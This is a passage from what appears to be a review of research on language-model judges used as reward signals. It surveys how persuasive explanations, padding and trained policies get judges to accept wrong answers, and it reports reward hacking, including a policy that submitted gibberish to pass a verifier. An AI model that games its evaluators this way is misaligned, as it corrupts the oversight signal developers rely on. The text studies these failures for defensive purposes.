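When a judge supplies a reward, a looser threshold is easier to correct than poorer discrimination. If every answer comes with an explanation and every score rises by the same amount, a developer can raise the pass mark. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, removes a uniform rise by subtracting the group's average. But if only some answers in a group carry a persuasive explanation, those answers score higher whether or not they are right, and training makes explanations more common. Poorer discrimination can't be fixed by moving the pass mark, because no pass mark can separate answers that the judge scores alike. The judges in this experiment already discriminated poorly without explanations, when their average rejection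 rates corresponded to a d′ of about 0.54, or an AUC of about 0.65 if the bell curves are accurate.

### What the explanation has to contain

The extra acceptance seems to require text that supports the particular answer. To check whether more text alone would have the same effect, Cai and colleagues wrote an empty explanation, a paragraph about "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" that would fit any image. It made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter, raising c by 0.95 on average, and they then rejected more than half of the right answers.

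Given the same control, the two judges that improved are not good evidence that a strong judge recognizes a bad argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers with no explanation, 67.7% with a plain justification and 69.8% with the empty text. It improved because some text was there, and the quality of the argument made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna also discriminated better with the empty text, but on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, plausible explanations lowered its rejections.

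In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. Qwen switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when it read only the final argument and 65.8% when it also read Hunyuan's chain of thought. Replacing that chain of thought with an equal length of meaningless padding gave a switch rate of 62.3%, and random tokens gave 61.6%. Repeating the conclusion to fill the space gave 70.9%, higher than the real chain of thought. These results seem at first to contradict the empty-explanation result.

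The two results can both hold, because the padding accompanied an argument for a specific answer, while Cai and colleagues' empty text replaced the argument. Meaningless text may make a specific claim more persuasive without being persuasive by itself. In both studies, mismatched text also reduced persuasion. When Zhao and colleagues inserted another model's reasoning about the same question, Qwen switched only 32.4% of the time, less often than with no reasoning. But they tested padding on only one weak reader, so we can't tell from their result whether length also sways stronger judges.

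### Varying the writer as well as the reader

The main experiment in *Reasoning or Rambling?* comes close to the crossed design that can separate the gap account from the judge account. It uses seven models from 2024 and 2025, three of which can run with their thinking mode (a chain of thought before the reply) on or off, making ten configurations. Each configuration acts both as a persuader, arguing for an answer, and as a persuadee, reading the argument and then answering. The persuadee is effectively a judge, although it picks one of four options instead of marking an answer right or wrong.

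The questions come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. The experimenters rearranged the options so that A was always right and the persuader always argued for D. They told the persuader to assume that D was true and counted only questions that the persuadee had answered correctly on its own. The persuasion rate is the share of those questions on which the persuadee then switched to D.

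Zhao and colleagues ranked persuaders and persuadees by mathematical ability and compared persuasion rates across the pairs. For a given persuader, the rate was clearly higher with weaker persuadees, but weakening the persuader for a given persuadee changed the rate much less. This does not match the gap account, which predicts that strengthening the persuader should raise the rate about as much as weakening the persuadee does. Zhao and colleagues report that the pattern held for almost all pairs and also on questions of opinion, where models were generally easier to persuade.

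Part of this asymmetry may come from how the experiment selects questions, which would weaken its apparent support for the judge account. Each model is tested only on questions it first answers correctly. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest, getting about 15 more right by luck. Then 15 of its 55 test questions, or 27%, are guesses that almost any argument could change. For a model that knows 80 answers, the figure is 5 in 85, or 6%. Such guesses would raise the rate at which weak models are persuaded but would not separate strong persuaders from weak ones. Always putting the right answer at A and the target at D could also skew the results for models biased towards either letter. When the positions were swapped, the pattern across models held but the absolute rates changed.

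Cai and colleagues have a smaller piece of evidence that the guessing problem doesn't affect. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the plain justifications for the same proposed answers. Gemini 3 Flash solves these questions more often than GPT-5.4 mini (73.9% against 52.2%), but its justifications lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.4 points, almost the same as the 12.7 points for the originals. The judges whose rejection rates fell most with one writer also tended to show the largest falls with the other (rank correlation 0.90). The effect depended much more on the judge than on which of these two models wrote the justifications.

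Which model wrote an argument matters more when two models argue against each other. In the legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis, four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments about 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Every judge configuration read the same randomly drawn pairs of opposing arguments. When the advocates had seen only the facts of the case, the more persuasive advocate in a pair won on average 60% to 63% of the time before the large proprietary judges and 65% to 70% before the large open ones. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, those ranges rose to 66% to 79% and 78% to 90%. Most judges showed little preference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

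The proprietary judges moved less here as well, though a smaller movement isn't necessarily better on cases that divided appeal judges. The result is weak evidence that an advocate's general capability matters, because Suttle and Lillis picked these four advocates after preliminary tests showed that they differed in persuasiveness. It does suggest why a persuader's skill might be hard to detect in a one-sided test. A judge that reads a single fluent argument has nothing to compare it with, so a passable argument may do nearly as well as an excellent one.

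### What a judge already knows

Judges can accept wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly themselves. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers and supporting arguments. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly on their own, but they rejected only 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 77% when given a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by about 6 points.

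The effect of judge strength is clearer on this set than on the harder one. Rejections fell for 11 of the 14 judges, all except GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are proprietary. The rejection rate for Gemma 3-4B, an open model from Google, fell from 73.8% to about 57%, while the rate for the 27B version fell from 83.3% to about 77%. Knowledge helps a judge only if it applies that knowledge to the answer, and stronger models may do this more reliably.

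### Thinking as a defence

Letting the judge think first made it harder to persuade in the multiple-choice experiment, as expected if the problem is that the judge doesn't work out the answer. Turning on the judge's thinking mode lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader kept its chain of thought private, and by 10.4 points when the persuader shared its reasoning. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also lowered the rate, but by less.

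When only the final argument was visible, thinking lowered the average persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest a persuader that thinks about a false claim may write doubts or contradictions into its argument. Sharing the chain of thought raised the rate by 21 points on average, but judging by the padding test, length probably accounts for much of that increase.

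Thinking seems to protect a model less reliably on questions without a known answer. For these, Zhao and colleagues measured how far a model's opinion moved on a five-point scale, as a share of the distance it could move. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan's opinion moved 0.87 of that distance without thinking and 0.53 with it. When DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader, Hunyuan's opinion moved 0.79 with or without thinking, and when Hunyuan itself was the persuader, the difference was only 0.03 or 0.04.

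Results for the legal judges are similarly mixed. Suttle and Lillis average a judge's persuadability over all pairs of advocates, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. When the advocates had seen only the facts, more reasoning lowered the average from 0.128 to 0.103 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.122 to 0.108 for GPT-5.1. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Pro and none for DeepSeek, and raised the average from 0.152 to 0.195 for Qwen3-32B. The lower setting still allowed the proprietary models some reasoning, which may have reduced the difference between the two settings.

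Cai and colleagues ran their proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting, so their main results probably understate what those models can do. They report that GPT-5.4 was only 58.9% accurate on the main set, even though they had kept only questions it answered correctly with extended thinking. In separate trials, they asked judges to reason before the verdict or to use various numerical scales, and explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. Telling ten judges to find their own answer first increased rejections of wrong answers by 13% relative to the persuasive condition without that instruction. Telling them to be conservative increased rejections by 25% on average, but the effect varied a lot between judges and was slightly negative for one.

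Thinking therefore seems to help a judge most when it can find the right answer by itself. A judge that reasons about a question it can't solve may pay more attention to the persuader's argument without having anything better to compare it with.

### The same argument from a user

A judge's resistance also depends on how the argument is presented. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets and collected pairs of answers that disagreed. They then showed each model the other model's answer in two settings. In one, a user replied to the model's answer with the opposing argument. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. The model's original answer was correct about half of the time.

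The models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user than when they compared the two answers as a judge. They also adopted it more often when the user's rebuttal included reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. A casual remark with little or no justification swayed them more than a formal critique did. Each argument came from a model that had reached that answer on its own, so the arguments were not written to deceive.

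This makes it risky to use persuadability measured in one setting to predict it in another. The grid of persuaders and persuadees presents the argument as another participant's contribution to a discussion, which is closer to conversation than to grading, so its persuasion rates may be higher than the same models would show as judges. The models might rank the same way in both settings, but that would need to be tested separately.

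### From fixed arguments to a policy that adapts

Fixed arguments can show how easily a judge is persuaded before a policy trains against it. A judge that accepts 70% of the wrong answers from a model that has never seen its verdicts is already a poor source of reward. The comparisons also show that judges differ far more than the writers tested so far, at least when one writer argues unopposed. This favours the judge account for untrained persuaders, subject to the reservation about lucky guesses.

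Results on a fixed set of arguments are much less informative about how often a judge will accept wrong answers after a policy trains against it, because they average over whatever arguments the writer happened to produce. Suppose one judge accepts 30% of wrong answers of every kind, and a second accepts 90% of wrong answers that end with a claim to have checked the working but only about 6% of all others. If 5% of the wrong answers end with that claim, the second judge accepts about 10% overall, a third as many as the first. If a policy trains against the second judge until nearly all of its wrong answers end with the claim, that judge will accept almost 90% of them, while the first would still accept only 30%.

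The data from the image judges suggest that real judges have different weaknesses. Cai and colleagues measured how much the judges agreed on which of the 41 techniques worked best, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, and got 0.14 to 0.16. An average over all 41 techniques doesn't show which one works best on each judge, and training against a judge would tend to reinforce that technique.

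A policy also has more freedom than the persuaders in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues told their persuaders which wrong answer to defend, whereas a policy can drift towards whichever wrong answers are easiest to defend. It can also merge the answer with its justification. When Cai and colleagues merged the two, judges' ratings of wrong answers rose by between 0.20 and 0.23, compared with about 0.14 otherwise. A stronger policy might use this freedom better than a weaker one, and the capability gap would then matter in training even though it has little visible effect with fixed arguments. Similarly, thinking mode may protect a judge against arguments written in advance but still leave errors that a policy can find when it is trained with that judge's verdicts as its reward.

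## Training policies of different sizes against frozen judges of different sizes

Only a training run can show whether a stronger policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner. The earliest runs that varied the size of both the policy and the judge used learned reward models as judges. These are language models whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train them on pairs of answers to give the higher number to the answer people prefer.

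### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and optimized policies against them. Having people grade every policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the smaller "proxy" models learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues trained each policy only on a proxy's scores, then scored its answers with the gold-standard model to measure how much they had really improved.

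Both scores rise at first. Later the proxy's score goes on rising while the gold score falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The constant α reflects how much early training helps, and β how quickly further training spoils the gain. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score equals βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to about 20 nats. A modest drop in β therefore lets the policy train much further before the gold score turns down.

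A simpler way to use a reward model is to sample n answers and keep the one it scores highest. For this method, the formula is d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so the evidence for it extends beyond the data used to choose it.

In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more training and a higher peak.

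Gao and colleagues tested policy size much more briefly, optimizing a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy did start from a higher gold score and gain less. A 3B reward model gave similar results. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter model, so a fivefold change in the parameter ratio made no visible difference to overoptimization, whereas changing the reward model's size shifted the whole curve. This favours the judge account, but the evidence comes from only two policies, and Gao and colleagues list a closer look at policy size as future work. They also warn that their models were too weak to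 actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Later work extended the curve more than it revised it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula fits the policies' win rates, as graded by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but identified no explicit law for it.

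The result on policy size received less scrutiny. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it as a reason for using a single policy of 410 million parameters. A comparison of two policies is weak support for that choice, and a learned reward model differs in several ways from a judge that reads a prompt and answers yes or no.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang pairs each of two policies with each of several prompted judges. Some pairings combine a larger gap with a weaker judge, and for these the gap account and the judge account make opposite predictions.

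The policies are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each first trained briefly on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both policies train against Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5B, 3B and 7B and a 3B Llama judge. The 0.5B policy also trains against an 8B Llama model and two OLMo-2 models of 1B and 7B. The 1.5B policy also trains against Qwen3-0.6B, the only judge smaller than its policy. There are 42 runs across the 12 pairings, with two to four runs for each.

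The table gives the judge's AUC before training, the average steps at which the fooled fraction h reached 0.3 and 0.5, and the value at which h plateaued late in training.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Onset, h = 0.3 | Onset, h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
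| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 39.0 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34.4 | 45.5 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 43.7 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
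| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 0.98 |

Wang is the sole author of this preprint, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running as an AI agent, wrote the code, ran the training, calculated the statistics and drafted the text. Wang posed the questions, designed each stage and checked the results, but these checks missed at least one error. The preprint says Gao and colleagues noted a conflict between their policy-size result and other internal findings, but their remark was about a different result, on how much preference data a reward model needs. Wang committed to a written plan before each stage and lists the departures from it, so readers can see which analyses were added later.

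### Did the policies learn anything?

No pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 4 percentage points, measured on 200 test problems with greedy decoding (no random sampling). The judges came to accept more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance. With the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the 0.5B policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training against weaker judges reduced accuracy more. With the 1B OLMo judge, the same policy ended at 2% accuracy with every answer accepted.

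To test whether 150 steps were too few to learn from any reward, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 test problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the judges might be due to the short training as much as to the rewards.

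The accuracy of answers sampled during training makes the results look better than they are. After 50 steps against the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on random samples had risen 23 points, but its greedy accuracy had changed by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy choose its most probable answers more consistently. Wang calls this sharpening, and it also occurred when the reward was based on the correct answers. In 33 of the 42 runs, h reached 0.3 before accuracy on the training samples peaked, so rising accuracy on those samples doesn't show that the judge is still reliable.

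### When the larger gap gives way sooner

Before training any policy against the 3B Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the pairing with the larger gap has the weaker judge. One compares a 0.5B policy trained against the 3B judge with a 1.5B policy trained against the 7B judge. The pairing with the 3B judge has the larger gap, 2.40 compared with 1.49. If the gap determines how quickly a policy learns to persuade its judge, the 0.5B policy should take at least as long to persuade the 3B judge as the 1.5B policy takes to persuade the 7B judge.

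The 0.5B policy pushed the 3B judge's h to 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps, 3.5 times as long, to do the same to the 7B judge. The ratio at the lower threshold of 0.3 is 2.6, which is probably more reliable because the 7B judge's h levels off just below 0.5. The 3B judge also ended up worse, with its h levelling off at 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the 7B judge.

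The difference in steps might arise because some policies change faster per step, so Wang also compared how far each policy had moved, measured by KL divergence, when h reached 0.3. Policies trained against the 3B judge had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats, and those trained against the 7B judge had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though only two of the four runs with the 7B judge recorded this distance. Reaching the same h against the 7B judge therefore took more optimization as well as more steps.

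The other comparison is between the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 0.5B policy, a gap of 1.76, and the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy, a gap of 0.99. Again, the larger gap did not protect the judge. The weaker 1.5B judge's h reached 0.5 after 19 steps and plateaued at 0.98, while the stronger 3B judge's h reached 0.5 after 37 steps and plateaued at 0.65.

These results contradict the claim that the capability gap alone determines how quickly a policy learns to persuade its judge. The gap may still have a smaller effect, because a judge's greater capability could outweigh a less favourable gap. A weaker policy might have taken even longer to persuade the 7B judge.

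### Two policies against the same judge

The table can be used to check this because four of the judges were paired with both policies. A smaller gap should make the 1.5B policy fool a given judge faster than the other policy does. At the 0.3 threshold, it was slower with the 1.5B and 3B Qwen judges and the 3B Llama judge, and about equally fast with the 7B Qwen judge. A more accurate policy might be slower because it writes fewer wrong answers for training to reinforce, but Wang does not test this.

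The result is different with the 7B judge at the 0.5 threshold, where the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps and the estimate for the 0.5B policy is 192. Under the rule Wang wrote in advance, this difference counts as a policy effect that appears only with the strong judge. It is the only result in the study that fits the gap account well, but Wang does not accept it as a policy effect, because h settles so close to 0.5 with both policies that small fluctuations determine whether a run crosses the threshold. The onsets at 0.3 and the distances moved also show no clear difference between the policies, and the plateaus are equal once Wang corrects for right answers that the checking program misread.

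The stronger policy's remaining mistakes may come from harder problems, which could also distort the comparison. Wang therefore looked at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. Late in training, h for the 7B judge on these problems was 0.37 with the 0.5B policy and 0.34 with the 1.5B policy, so there was still no sign that the stronger policy fooled the judge more.

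These are good reasons to doubt the original verdict, but Wang found them after seeing the data. If the study is held to its own rule, its results give some support for a gap effect with strong judges.

### What twelve pairings can separate

Wang also calculated rank correlations over all 12 pairings. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the pairings in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

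| | With the judge's AUC | With the capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, h = 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |

The AUC correlates more strongly with both outcomes than the gap does, and only its correlation with the plateau has an interval that excludes zero. Judges that graded better before training tended to be fooled less by the end.

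This still doesn't establish that AUC predicts better than the gap. The difference between the two correlations is −0.38 for plateau (interval −0.95 to 0.00) and 0.36 for onset (interval 0.00 to 0.91). Both intervals reach zero, and they are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

More judges would not help much to separate Wang's gap from the judge's AUC in these correlations, because the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy. The two measures therefore rank the judges identically within the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy and within the five with the 1.5B policy. They differ only in how they rank one policy's pairings against the other's, so all of the evidence that could separate them comes from a single contrast between two small policies.

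### Judges of the same size from different families

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. Against the 0.5B policy, the plateau fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew, from 0.83 to 0.67 for Llama, and from 0.99 to 0.85 for OLMo, although the interval for the OLMo difference reaches zero. The two Llama judges come from different releases, as do the two OLMo judges, so size may not be the only cause of those differences. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that weakening a frozen judge speeds up hacking.

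Judge size predicts resistance to persuasion much less well across model families than within one. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The 3B Llama and Qwen judges had about the same plateau, though the Llama judge's AUC was much closer to that of the 1.5B Qwen judge. The 7B Qwen judge was the most resistant of all, even though a Qwen policy might be expected to share its blind spots and fool it easily.

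AUC ranks the three large judges correctly but understates the differences between them. The Llama and OLMo judges differ by only 0.013 in AUC but by 0.18 in plateau, so a developer who chose between them on AUC alone would have little warning that one is much worse to train against.

Wang tested eight candidates for a better predictor. The most promising measured how steeply the probability that an answer is right rises with the judge's raw score. On the first eight pairings, its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then locked the fitted formulas and tested them on three new judges (the 8B Llama model and the two OLMo models). The new predictor put one pair of judges in the wrong order, while AUC ordered all three correctly and had about half the average error. But guessing would order three judges correctly one time in six, so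 this result is only weak evidence for AUC.

### A judge smaller than the policy

Every judge except Qwen3-0.6B was at least as large as its policy, so most of the study covers only half of the range in which the gap might matter. Wang compared this small judge, which had an AUC of 0.702, with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, which faced the same policy and had a slightly lower AUC of 0.677. If the policy had persuaded the small judge faster or more completely despite that judge's higher AUC, that would have suggested that the gap matters.

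The small judge's h rose more slowly than the larger judge's. It reached 0.3 after 18 steps, compared with 17 for the larger judge, and 0.5 after 30 steps, compared with 21. Both plateaus were close to 1, which left almost no room for the small judge's to be higher.

The test is also weaker than the parameter ratio suggests, because Qwen3-0.6B solves the test problems about as well as the policy. The judge also comes from a newer family and takes its prompt in a different format. Family clearly matters, because the 3B Llama judge had almost the same AUC with this policy but took about twice as long to persuade at the lower threshold.

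### Reward models that compare stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varies both sizes over a wider range, with Qwen3 policies from 0.6B to 8B and Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B. In its creative-writing task, the policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge picks the better one, and online direct preference optimization makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Wang notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected an earlier version of the paper.

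Stories have no correct answers to check against, so Raychev and colleagues used a 32B gold-standard judge as the ground truth. They trained it on story pairs from Reddit, and it agrees with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on its labels. They also used it to compare stories from different points in training and converted the results into Elo ratings.

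Training against larger judges produced better policies. When the judges answered without reasoning, a 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a 4B judge, 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. The 231-point gap between the policies trained with the 4B and 14B judges means that the gold-standard judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 79% of the time. Increasing the judge's size therefore helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The trend was less regular among reasoning judges, where training against the 8B judge worked slightly better than training against the 14B one.

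These results don't separate the two accounts, because the policy stays the same while the judge improves. Raychev and colleagues also trained policies of four sizes against a 4B judge. Larger policies generally received higher ratings, but they would write better stories anyway, so the timing of each policy's peak gold rating is more relevant. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. After its peak, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

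The gap account predicts that a stronger policy will peak earlier, and this is the clearest example among these experiments. But with a 4B judge that gives only a verdict, the 8B policy peaked at step 450. The two pairings had the same sizes but followed very different courses, so the parameter gap alone can't explain the early decline.

The contrast may also come from the choice of gold-standard judge. It gives verdicts without reasoning, as do the judges whose policies kept improving, and all of them are Qwen3 models. If they share weaknesses, a policy could fool both its training judge and the gold-standard judge, and its gold rating would keep rising. One sign of this is that, with a 4B policy and a 4B judge without reasoning, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. Another is that when a different and much larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies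 trained by the two kinds of judge, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a judge without reasoning only 42 times. Each pairing also had just one run, so chance could explain some of the difference in timing.

### More accurate verifiers that still fail

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems against much smaller judges, which they call verifiers. The verifiers are given the correct answer. A program first checks whether the policy's answer matches it, and the verifier then checks only the answers the program rejects, since some are right but written in an unusual form.

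One verifier was an ordinary 1.5B reasoning model. Another was the same model after extra training to recognize matching answers, which made it a better judge by two measures. It accepted 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

The more accurate verifier was the worse one to train against. The policy reached an average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the ordinary model as verifier, 55.6% with the more accurate one, and 55.0% with the program alone. After about 450 training iterations with the more accurate verifier, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as the gold-standard judge, rated the answers lower and lower. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

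The parameter ratio doesn't explain this result, because both verifiers were the same size and were used to train the same policy. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, because it predicts the opposite result. Judge quality can explain it only if "quality" includes how a judge handles answers that don't appear in normal test sets.

The ordinary verifier also had serious weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues gave it meaningless symbols directly, it accepted them 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the more accurate version. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this during training. If so, a stronger policy would have hacked the same verifier, much as the gap account predicts, but they didn't train one.

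Chance is another explanation, since training can reinforce only what the policy happens to write. Lyu and colleagues ran a control in which they deliberately gave the judge a known weakness. In 76,800 samples, the policy produced only 5 answers of the kinds they were tracking, and no hacking followed. A stronger policy might produce such answers more often because it explores more widely, or less often because it writes sensible mathematics more consistently.

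Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool with prepared tricks, but specialized ones were easier to fool. Averaged over all the tricks, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the false answers, while a version of the same size specialized in mathematics accepted 12.0%. A 3B verifier trained to give a direct verdict resisted almost all the tricks. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

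### Conflicting results or different judges

Wang finds that more accurate judges end up less fooled, whereas Huang and colleagues find that a more accurate verifier fails sooner. Raychev and colleagues also find that a more accurate judge can be worse for training. They saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its own training, and the version that agreed with the gold-standard judge on 79.2% of pairs produced better policies than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

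The conflict probably comes from how the judges became more accurate. Wang's judges are general models not trained further as judges, and the better ones are mostly larger. Greater general ability should help with unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones. The other two studies raised accuracy by training one model on a particular set of answers, which can teach it shortcuts that work on that set but fail on the policy's later answers. Wang also limits the AUC finding to judges without such training. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore more informative for comparing models without judge training than for comparing versions of one model.

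The studies also measure different kinds of failure. Training against the reward models of Gao and colleagues improved the policy at first and later made it worse. Training against Wang's judges produced almost no detectable gain in accuracy even early on, so there was no real peak for a stronger policy to reach sooner. Policy size could therefore affect when a peak occurs, as Raychev and colleagues saw with reasoning judges, even though Wang found that it had little effect on how fast the false-positive rate rose.

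The evidence on policy size is limited in every study. Gao and colleagues and Wang each tried two sizes, and Raychev and colleagues tried four with one run each. Wang acknowledges that testing two sizes can't rule out a threshold of ability above which a policy suddenly begins to exploit a judge that weaker policies did not. A 1.5B policy that solves 61% of grade-school problems may be well below any such threshold. Wang proposes a stronger test that adds a second task and uses a judge smaller than the policy but from the same family, to separate the effect of size from that of family.

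## Judges that reason before they score

A developer can strengthen a judge without making it larger by having it write out a chain of thought before its verdict. Wang did not test this, because the judges in that study answer with a single word. Thinking made some models harder to persuade with fixed arguments, mostly on questions they could solve, but this may not carry over to training, which can produce new arguments. The fullest evidence on training against reasoning judges comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared judges with and without reasoning on open-ended requests.

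### Training the judges

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. It reasoned at its highest effort setting and then gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They chose it partly because anyone can read and copy its reasoning. They avoided a large Qwen3 model because the smaller judges would also be Qwen3 models, which might have biased the comparison.

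The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and they learned from about 164,000 answers that the gold-standard judge had scored. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which stopped at 8B because of the cost, first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's chain of thought along with its score, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

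1 − (judge's score − gold-standard judge's score)² / 81

or −1 for an output without a valid score. A judge that is 3 points off still earns 0.89. In practice this stage mainly improved the format, cutting malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score. For example, if a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. Throughout training, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests. Liu and colleagues call the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described "reward hacking".

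### Judges that only give a score

The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. In most runs the training judge's scores climbed to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard scores peaked and then fell steeply. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores generally peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models.

Using a larger judge delayed the failure but did not prevent it, even though the 14B judge had nearly twice as many parameters as the largest policy. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with a KL penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting point. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold-standard scores showed the same hacking at every weight.

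### Scores that keep rising

Against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' scores rose on both scales. The gold-standard scores climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. The scores alone would suggest a clear success, because a 4B judge that reasons had apparently done what a 14B judge without reasoning could not.

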